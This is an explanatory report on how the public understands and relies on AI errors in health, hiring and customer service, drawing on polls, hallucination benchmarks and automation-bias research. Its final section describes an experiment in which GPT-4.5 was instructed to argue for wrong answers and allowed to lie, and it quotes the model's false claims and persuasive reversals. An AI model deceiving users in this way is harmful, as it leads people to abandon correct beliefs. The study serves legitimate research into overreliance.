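# What the public understands about AI errors in healthcare, hiring and customer service

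## What it means to understand AI errors, and how it is measured

Many people now encounter artificial intelligence (AI) in situations where a wrong answer can do harm. A patient asks a chatbot whether their symptoms require a doctor, a recruiter reads a list of applicants ranked by software, and a customer asks a company's chatbot about a refund and gets a reply that no employee has seen. These systems are often right, but when they are wrong, the harm depends partly on whether the person reading the output can tell. Research on the public understanding of AI errors studies this ability by examining what people without technical training know about how the systems fail and what they do with the answers they get.

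Patients, recruiters and customers use the system themselves, and they can follow its output, check it or ignore it. A job applicant has none of these choices because the output goes to the recruiter, and the applicant may never learn that software was involved. Understanding errors therefore mostly means judging an output for users, while for applicants it means knowing that a system was involved, what it could have got wrong and how to object. When a recruiter accepts a bad ranking, the applicant bears the consequences.

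### How the systems go wrong

An error mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. The best known in chatbots is the hallucination, researchers' term for a false statement that reads as plausible. Chatbots run on large language models, which build text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so the text can be plausible without being true. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, gives the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 28.0 million would be wrong, but it has the right unit and number of decimals, so a reader without a handbook would have no reason to doubt it.

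Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because every sentence in the answer may be true. Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts when answering questions about software, and scored 14 points lower on that test. In healthcare, an answer about a painkiller could be accurate but omit the warning against taking it with another drug.

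Misjudged urgency matters most in healthcare. Undertriage means recommending less urgent care than the case needs, as when someone with crushing chest pain is told to book an appointment next week. Overtriage is the opposite mistake, such as sending someone with an ordinary cold to the emergency department.

Unlike the other error modes, bias between groups may not be visible in a single output. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the social problems such models could bring, cites 2023 press reporting that ChatGPT used nouns such as "expert" and "integrity" for men and was more likely to call women a "beauty" or a "delight". Anyone who read just one of these descriptions would see a compliment. The pattern appears only when someone compares many outputs, which a recruiter with a short list seldom does and an applicant cannot do.

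The last error mode concerns tone, which can be equally confident whether an answer is right or wrong and so gives readers little help in judging accuracy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews experiments in which people judged fluent, well-structured text more trustworthy regardless of its accuracy. People also tended to trust answers that came with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, though their trust typically fell once they looked the references up.

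### Right on average, wrong case by case

Reliance means acting on a system's output, which is different from saying that one trusts it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Calibration is the match between how reliable people think a system is and how reliable it actually is; researchers sometimes call a mismatch a calibration gap. Error detection is the separate skill of telling wrong outputs from correct ones, case by case.

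A user's trust can be well calibrated to an assistant's accuracy even if the user cannot detect its errors. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user who knows this accepts 80% of the answers, chosen at random. On average, the user accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The overreliance rate is therefore 80%, because the user accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers, and the underreliance rate is 20%, because the user rejects 16 of the 80 right ones.

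| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Detects some errors | 72 | 8 | 40% | 10% |
| Detects every error | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Three of these four users each accept 80 answers, so a researcher who recorded only how often people accepted the assistant's answers could not tell them apart. The researcher could distinguish them by subtracting the share of wrong answers each user accepts from the share of right answers they accept. The random user accepts 80% of both, so the difference is zero. The user who detects some errors accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a difference of 50 percentage points.

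The random user also does worse than someone who never questions the assistant. If accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as good calls, the random user makes 64 + 4 = 68 good calls in 100, while the user who accepts everything makes 80. If accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, a person who cannot detect errors does best to reject everything. Accepting 80% at random never beats both of these simple policies, whatever the relative harm of the two mistakes. Telling people how accurate a system is can therefore help them decide whether to use it at all, but it does not make them better at spotting wrong answers.

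### Why one rule of thumb cannot serve

Real users rarely have a figure like 80 in 100, and no single figure would hold across the products they use. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes a measure that shows how much models vary. The firm asks models difficult factual questions from fields that include health, law and business, without giving them web search or other tools. Jackson and colleagues report that in the original version, instructions before each question told the model to answer only if confident, and that declining was better than being wrong. A second model graded each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

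The firm then sets aside every question that the model answered correctly and looks at the rest. The "hallucination rate" is the share of those remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it did not know:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A model's guessing rate is how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer, instead of saying so. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Someone who had learned from Gemini 4 Argon that chatbots usually admit ignorance would be wrong to expect the same of GPT-6.2 Astra.

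The share of all answers that are wrong is much lower than the 59%, though the two are easy to confuse. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its guessing rate of 11% applies to the other 42%, which comes to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm's net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) and the guessing rate of 50% imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave over three times as many wrong answers.

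A low guessing rate does not prove that a model knows much either. In the 2025 edition of the test, Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed on only 26% of the questions it could not answer correctly, a low rate at the time. But it answered just 16% of all the questions correctly, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

These figures also date quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a rate of 88% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. That figure is only loosely comparable with the 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, because Artificial AnalysisL removed questions that had become too easy when it introduced the current version of the test, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The questions are also hard by design, so the rates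 don't carry over to a patient's question about a rash. They do show that a lesson learned from one product, or from last year's version of it, can mislead. A customer in a company's chat window often cannot find out which model is answering.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists were studying reliance on machines long before chatbots, and two of their findings still frame the subject. They point in opposite directions.

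Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, Skitka describes an early experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

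Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid made more errors when it gave wrong instructions. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today argued in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. Still, the students with the aid performed better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, even though they made new kinds of mistakes.

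In medicine, AI can also bring both better accuracy and overreliance. BrainFacts, in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, describes a 2023 study of 40 clinicians who examined knee scans for torn ligaments. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Evidence of overreliance therefore does not by itself show that people would be better off without the system.

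Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the human alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

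The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet participants who had watched it work were less confident in it and less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. They compare it to a driver who dismisses a badly chosen detour but stops trusting a GPS that chose the same one.

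This may not be a general dislike of machines, since the subject matter makes a difference. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and they describe the earlier evidence as mixed. In earlier studies, for instance, people relied more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of surgery more often than a computer's.

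What people see of the errors also matters. Dietvorst's participants learned afterwards whether the advice was correct (ground-truth feedback), and the aversion followed from that. In ordinary life, people get such feedback only some of the time. A customer finds out fairly soon whether a promised refund arrives. But a patient who recovers may never know whether the advice was good or the illness passed by itself, and a recruiter does not see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Errors that stay hidden do little to trigger aversion or correct overreliance.

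Experts can also underrely on AI. Sadeddine and colleagues cite a randomized study in which ChatGPT alone reasoned better about complex case histories than doctors who could use it. They see this as a possible sign that doctors resist correct advice, but the doctors may also have asked ChatGPT worse questions.

Companies try to manage both problems with disclaimers and human review. Disclaimers are notices that a system can be wrong or does not replace a professional. In human review, a person can change or reject a recommendation before it takes effect. Neither gives people the skill to detect errors. Sadeddine and colleagues predict that users will click disclaimers away as they do cookie banners, but they report no measurement of this. For human review, BrainFacts describes hiring research in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help.

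### Five ways to measure understanding

The simplest method is to ask people how well they understand AI errors. Ryser and colleagues did something close to this in an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among the 187 who used language models, 82% knew of hallucinations. In addition, 68% said they had encountered one, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Self-ratings like these measure how prepared people feel, but they miss errors that people didn't notice. Someone who believes every false answer from a chatbot may report never having encountered an error. Survey questions can also influence the answers. The questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, and a few respondents wrote that seeing it had made them doubt everything AI had told them before.

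Opinion polls ask about AI use, worries and habits in a sample meant to represent a whole population. Only a well-drawn poll can measure how common a belief is, or whether it differs between old and young. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so their percentages cannot be generalized in this way. Polls are weaker at linking reported habits to their results. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, but that figure does not show how many of the unchecked outputs were wrong. Answers about trust also depend on what people have in mind. One of Ryser's respondents put trust at 100% when a mistake would not matter and at 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

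Knowledge tests use questions that have right answers, such as whether a chatbot can make up a source, instead of asking for opinions. They expose people who overrate their own knowledge. But a person can know a fact and fail to use it, as Skitka's experiment shows. The researchers questioned the students afterwards to check that they had understood the instructions. All the students who had the aid remembered that the gauges were accurate, and 37 of the 40 knew that the aid was not perfectly reliable. They would have passed a knowledge test on the same point that they failed to apply in the simulator.

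In a rating task, people read real AI outputs and judge how accurate or trustworthy each one is. This comes closest to measuring error detection directly, provided that the set contains both right and wrong outputs. If every output is wrong, a participant who is suspicious of everything gets a perfect score. Rating also differs from everyday use because being asked to judge accuracy puts people on guard, while a worried parent typing a question at midnight may not be, and because a careless rating has no consequences for the participant.

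What people say about their trust in advice can differ from what they do, so some experiments record whether they follow it. Dietvorst and colleagues asked for confidence ratings on a five-point scale, but their main measure was a choice with money at stake. In Skitka's study, students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Their estimates suggested that they trusted the aid too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

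Behavioural experiments also have limits. The researcher decides how often the system fails, and an unrealistic failure rate can make participants unrealistically cautious. In some designs, the assistant gives wrong advice every time. Following advice does not prove that a participant believes it, because someone who is tired or hurried may take the easiest option. In medicine, researchers cannot ethically let sick people act on advice known to be dangerous, so participants usually judge invented cases, with nothing at stake for their own health.

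## What polls show about use, worry and checking

### What people think they know

Since 2022, the polling company Ipsos has asked adults around the world whether they agree with the statement "I have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is". According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 64% agreed in 2022, 67% in 2023 and 2024, and 68% in 2025. The 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4. The countries surveyed have changed over the years, so a shift of a few points may not reflect a change in opinion. Fewer people, 53% in 2025, agreed that they knew which types of products and services use AI. That question matters more to customers and job applicants, who can't watch for errors from software they don't know is being used.

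American polls from 2026 show how much people's ratings of their own AI knowledge depend on the answers offered. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of US adults call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people how much they felt they knew and offered "a great deal", "a good amount", "just some" and "hardly anything". Only 45% chose one of the top two answers in March 2026, compared with 47% in April 2025. Someone with middling knowledge can count as knowledgeable in Gallup's poll by choosing "somewhat", but would probably choose "just some" in Quinnipiac's, as 34% did.

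Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey that included a test of what people knew about AI. Between July 5 and August 1, 2026, researchers asked 5,154 US adults to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. Although 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works, the average score was 48%. People who used AI every day scored 49% on average, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

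The public's score of 48% is close to the 50% that random guessing would produce on average, though it may reflect some knowledge if respondents could answer "not sure" and the researchers counted that as wrong. The comparison between groups is more informative, because daily users were 23 percentage points more likely than the public as a whole to say they understood the basics but scored only one point higher.

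The test measures knowledge of errors better than any of the self-ratings, but it may still not measure it well. The university's announcement does not list the 12 statements, and a person can know what a language model is without knowing that it invents references. The researchers also used people who take online surveys rather than a random sample, though they weighted the responses to match the population.

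### Asking a chatbot about health

In a late February poll, KFF, a health policy research organization, found that 32% of US adults had taken health questions to a chatbot in the past year. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), most of them wanted quick advice, but trouble affording or getting care also played a part, particularly for younger adults. PBS reports that about eight in ten adults in the same poll had sought health information from a doctor or other professional. On the whole, chatbots don't seem to have stopped people from seeking professional care.

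*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a similar figure from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. Pew asked 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, whether they ever used chatbots for any of eight health reasons, and 34% named at least one. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms. Fifteen percent used them to help decide whether to see a doctor, and undertriage is the main concern with that use.

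| Group of US adults | Share who use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 44% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 40% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 32% |
| Aged 65 and over | 17% |
| Four-year college degree or more | 44% |
| Some college | 34% |
| High school or less | 23% |
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Lower income | 28% |

The table shows that younger, better educated and richer people are more likely to use chatbots for health. This is consistent with the KFF finding about cost and access, which concerns why people ask. Lower-income adults are less likely to ask a chatbot, but those who do may be more likely to ask because they can't see a doctor. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reports that people without regular access to care trust AI slightly more. They also have less chance of learning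 from a doctor that an answer was wrong.

Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) reported a much higher figure from a poll it commissioned of 1,007 US adults, conducted from January 16 to 20, 2026. It reported that 51% had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. Only 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024.

The 51% is hard to reconcile with the other polls. People who made an important health decision with AI should be a subset of those who asked it about health, and KFF and Pew put that larger group at about a third of adults. The poll's margin of error, 3.5 points, is too small to explain the gap. Some of the difference may come from the word "AI", which also covers the summaries at the top of search results. Six in ten adults read those summaries, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119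 adults in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

Another possibility is that the pollsters asked only people who already use AI. Ohio State says that 62% use AI to help understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the detailed results of the June survey, reports that 50% of chatbot users turned to chatbots to figure out the cause of symptoms, equal to only 25% of all adults. If Ohio State's 51% also describes users, the share of all adults is far smaller. But the announcement attributes the figure to all adults surveyed and does not include the question, so this remains a guess.

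Even taken at face value, the 51% figure does not measure mistakes. Respondents judged for themselves which decisions were important, and many may have followed good advice. Ravi Tripathi, the center's chief health informatics officer, warned in the announcement that AI is inaccurate 2% of the time but gave no source, and no single error rate applies to every product.

### When someone else uses the AI

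Patients can tell when they are typing into a chatbot, but they know much less about the AI that their doctors use. In the June survey, Pew asked people whether, as far as they knew, a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care. 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Pew did not compare the answers with medical records, so some who said no may be mistaken.

People with more education were more likely to say that a healthcare provider had used AI. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report that 25% of people with a postgraduate degree said this, compared with 11% of those with a high school diploma or less. Nearly half of each group were unsure. Of the 607 respondents who said a provider had used AI, only 22% felt they understood extremely or very well how it was used. Most adults (72%) thought it extremely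 or very important for providers to tell them when they use AI, but 53% felt they had little or no say in whether providers used it.

In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans to compare AI with people at tasks including hiring recommendations and medical advice. Americans still think AI does worse at every task included in both polls. The share who think it does worse at medical advice fell by five points, while the share for hiring recommendations hardly changed. These polls measure what people believe about AI's performance, and people can underestimate it as badly as they can overestimate it.

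In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would keep AI out altogether. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist while a person made the final decision, which makes that option less popular than using no AI.

Pew's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that people were generally open to AI handling medical and administrative tasks if a human reviews its work. They were most receptive to AI translating for patients and least receptive to AI deciding on insurance claims.

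These answers show which uses of AI people would accept, but not whether they know how the systems fail. Someone may object to software making hiring decisions because the practice seems unfair or impersonal, even if the software never made a mistake. People who support human review also assume that the reviewer will notice a bad recommendation, but nobody asked respondents how often they think that happens.

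The Rutgers finding closest to customer service is that 76% want companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, while fewer than 6% are against it. The same share want employers to disclose when AI evaluates applicants or workers. The customer finding is weak evidence of whether people expect a company's chatbot to get the company's policy wrong, because a decision about a customer, such as refusing a refund, is different from a chatbot's answer about the refund policy.

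### Whether worry makes people careful

Americans trust AI more to provide accurate information than to make unbiased decisions. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 how much they trusted AI to do each. For accurate information, 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 45% not much or not at all. For unbiased decisions, the figures were 32% and 56%. These questions measure general attitudes toward AI, because they don't specify a product or a particular task.

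In Pew's June survey, 60% were uncomfortable with AI for healthcare tasks like diagnoses and treatments, while 34% used chatbots for health. These shares add up to less than 100%, so the two groups could have no members in common. The figures therefore don't show that people who are wary of AI are hypocrites who use chatbots anyway, or that they are careful with the answers they get.

In the Ohio State figures, 58% of respondents did not say they were open to AI in their care, and 51% relied on it for a decision. If both figures describe the whole sample, at least 9% of respondents must belong to both groups, because the two add up to 109%. Those respondents may still be consistent, since a person can reasonably object to a doctor handing over a diagnosis to software and still ask a chatbot about a sore knee.

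Kikuchi and colleagues provide better evidence by splitting one survey's respondents by attitude. Among adults who felt more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 60% used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who felt more concerned than excited. Worried adults were therefore much less likely to use chatbots for health, though about one in five still did.

The Rutgers survey seems to conflict with Pew's, since 48% of daily AI users said they were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% among all adults. The difference may come from the questions. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while Rutgers respondents could say they were worried even if they were also excited.

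Young adults use chatbots for health more than any other age group, but they also worry more about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and themselves. In Gallup's survey, 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

Much of the worry about AI concerns jobs and privacy rather than wrong answers. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, and Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten expected it to make their personal information less secure. A person can hold both views and still believe what a chatbot tells them about a rash. Doubts about accuracy do put some people off chatbots. Among adults who never use them, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and concerns about privacy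 and accuracy were the next most common.

People who use chatbots for health often doubt their accuracy too. An earlier Pew survey questioned 5,111 adults from October 20 to 26, 2025, and found that 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. Only 18% of users rated the information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found the tools very convenient, Healthcare Dive reports. In June 2026, about 95% of people who used chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful. Despite their doubts, people evidently use chatbots because the tools are quick and often free. This can be sensible if they check the answers that matter.

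### Who checks the answers

In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 US adults from May 27 to 30, 2026, more than a quarter said they had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). About as many said they had used AI for medical information that week, but these may have been different people, and the unchecked answers may not have been about health.

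In *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll conducted by the Associated Press and NORC from July 29 to August 10, just 20% of US adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and Bickmore recruited 300 English-speaking adults from several countries in May 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 297 who passed an attention check. They asked participants about each kind of online source they had used for health in the past year, with separate questions on whether they had cross-checked the information and whether they had followed it.

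Only 63 of the 297 people had used a chatbot for health information. Of these, 12 (19%) said they had cross-checked the information and 30 (48%) had followed it. Of the 291 search engine users, 144 (49%) said they had cross-checked the information and 184 (63%) had followed it.

Sixty-three people can give only a rough estimate. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is about

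1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 12 of 63, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way, so the true share of checkers could be between 9% and 29%. For 30 of 63, the margin is about 12 points, and the share of followers could be between 35% and 60%. Yun and Bickmore chose their sample size to give a margin of about 4 points, but that applies only to questions they asked everyone, such as whether people used chatbots for health at all. The formula also assumes a random sample. People who sign up for Prolific tend to be comfortable with technology, and a larger sample from the same website would not remove that bias.

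People checked chatbots' answers less often than search engines' results, and the gap is too wide to be sampling noise. The reason is less clear, but the two groups may have asked different questions. Only 27% of chatbot users had asked about medication, compared with 51% of search engine users, so fewer of the chatbots' answers may have seemed worth checking. Yun and Bickmore suggest that people use chatbots more cautiously because they follow the advice less often, but checking it less often is hardly a sign of caution.

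The totals also do not show how many people followed advice they had not checked. The number could be as low as 18, if all 12 people who checked were among the 30 who followed the advice, or as high as 30, if none of them were. That is between 29% and 48% of this small group, before allowing for sampling error. Nobody knows how much of the advice was wrong, so we cannot tell from the survey whether people relied on it too much or sensibly used a good answer. Likewise, the 33 people who did not report following the advice may have avoided a mistake or ignored something useful. The chatbots of May 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

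Yun and Bickmore's data allow a limited test of whether wary people check more. Participants rated their general attitude to AI on four items, and those with warmer attitudes tended to check online health information slightly less and follow it slightly more. The rank correlations, which can run from −1 to 1, were −0.13 for checking and 0.13 for following. Each accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's rankings. They cover all the online sources a person used, not just chatbots, and are among 40 correlations the researchers calculated, about two of which would pass the usual test of significance by chance. Years of education had no detectable link with checking.

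## An experiment with assistants that are always wrong

People who don't check each of a chatbot's answers could still learn from experience how much to trust it. Polls can't show whether they do, because pollsters don't know which answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). They controlled how often an assistant was right, let people talk to it several times, and then measured how many still followed its advice.

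### Thirty questions and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Half the questions were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. The researchers wanted questions that people often get wrong, and 90 students who tried them scored 47% on average, slightly worse than guessing.

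In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Was the jar half full on day 5 or day 9? The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more to fill the jar on day 10. Day 5 is tempting because 5 is half of 10, but the jar is only 1/32 full that day.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first two experiments this was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Participants were told that it was "an advisor" that might not always be correct, and were asked to think critically. The model's own instructions gave it an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Conversations could last up to five minutes, but in the first experiment they averaged just over one minute and six messages. Participants then answered the question again and rated their confidence again.

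The first four conversations established the assistant's record. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer all four times, twice or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of them and disagreed in the other two, so people could not judge it by how often it took their side. On the fifth question it always disagreed, and the main result is the share of people who switched to its answer.

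The paper reproduces a conversation in which an assistant that had been right four times in a row talked a participant out of a correct answer. Assistants arguing for a false answer nearly always made false statements. One example, from the researchers' guide to labelling the transcripts, is "in fact, 90% of people live in the Southern hemisphere", when the true share is closer to 10%.

Some false answers were hard to defend. On the sourdough question, an assistant arguing for day 9 could point out that the jar "must've been half-full just one day earlier". An assistant arguing for day 5 had no such argument and gave up in 54% of those conversations, compared with 4% of all conversations. The labelling guide's example of giving up is "Ah you're right, I see the mistake I've made".

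### What people learned with feedback and without it

The first experiment involved 123 psychology students at an American university. After each conversation they saw the correct answer, so by the fifth question they had clear evidence of how good the assistant was. For the fifth question, the researchers chose one that the student had been unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. When the assistant had always been right, 95% of students switched to its answer, and 61% still switched when it had always been wrong.

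Some of that 61% would have switched anyway, because people who are unsure change their minds easily. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of a random switch as

(1 − c) ÷ 2

where c is the person's original confidence. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone with no idea switches half the time. At 21% confidence the figure is about 40%. The always-wrong assistant did beat this baseline, but by much less than the 61% suggests.

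The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students and no feedback. This time the assistant's record made no visible difference, as 90% followed the one that had always been right and 89% followed the one that had always been wrong.

Since the two experiments took place at different times, their students might have differed. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also changed the last question to the one each student had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, and had the assistant always argue for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students followed the assistant that had always been right before, and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

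The table shows the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer on the last question, grouped by how often the adviser had been right in the first four conversations. The fourth experiment included human advisers.

| Experiment and adviser | People advised | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
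| 2: AI conversation | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: AI hint only | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: AI hint only | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human conversation | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The 48% and 38% in the third experiment could be taken to mean that people without feedback preferred the assistant that was always wrong. The groups are too small to support that. The standard error of the difference between two shares is

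√(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

With 97 people split roughly evenly between the groups, the standard error of the gap is about 10 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 20 points either way. The observed gap is only 10 points. Jones and colleagues calculate that if the assistant's record had no effect, there would be a 35% chance of a gap at least this large. A modest effect in either direction remains possible, but not one close to the 46-point gap that appeared with feedback.

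The 67% in the third experiment measures misplaced trust, because everyone got wrong advice on the last question. Those who followed it gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Among people whose assistant had always been right before, 38% made this mistake without feedback and 67% made it with feedback. The difference is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

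Feedback therefore protected people from an assistant with a bad record but left them vulnerable to the first error of an assistant with a good one. It improved their calibration but not their ability to spot errors. That vulnerability matters because people are more likely to keep using a product that is usually right than one that always fails.

### Trust that starts high

Most people trusted the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those whose AI adviser gave a different answer from theirs in the first conversation switched to its answer, before it had any track record.

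Whether people changed how often they gave way to the assistant depended on feedback. In the first experiment, the share who gave way when the assistant disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth if it was always wrong, and from 77% to 54% if it was right half the time. The share rose from 80% to 95% if it was always right. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, the share did not change systematically in any group.

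Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and then lose it rather than gain more. The evidence that people lose trust is strong, but the evidence that trust doesn't grow is weaker, partly because a share that starts at 83% has little room to rise. The third experiment suggests that trust can grow, since people followed a previously accurate assistant much more often if they had seen its answers confirmed. In the fourth, an exploratory comparison also showed a rise from 74% to 90% for AI advisers with a perfect record, although the result was weaker when the researchers compared it with all first conversations.

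Anyone used to ordinary chatbots had good reason to trust this one at first. Participants in the first experiment got only 49% of the 30 questions right on their own, and the model could answer such questions correctly when it wasn't instructed to mislead. Their mistake was to keep deferring to it after four bad answers, though without feedback they had little way of knowing that the answers were bad.

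People did notice some of the errors. In the third experiment, during the first four questions of conversations without feedback, they switched to the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. But people who had resisted a false answer were no warier of the assistant on the last question. One possible explanation, according to Jones and colleagues, is that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

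Noticing an error also depended on already knowing the subject. Across the four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their original answer were about as easy to move toward a false answer as toward a true one. At 90% confidence, an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a false answer. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, where they were least able to tell true from false.

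Participants' opinions reflected the assistants' accuracy better than their behaviour did. In the first experiment, 61% of those with the always-wrong assistant followed its advice, but participants in that group then rated their likelihood of following it in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. In the second, participants said that the always-right assistant made fewer errors than the other two, but they followed all three equally. A survey alone would have found some scepticism but not how little it affected what people did.

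### Bare hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, just over half the students saw a single message that named one answer as correct, without reasons, instead of talking to the assistant. On the last question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who talked to the assistant. The arguments made the advice more persuasive.

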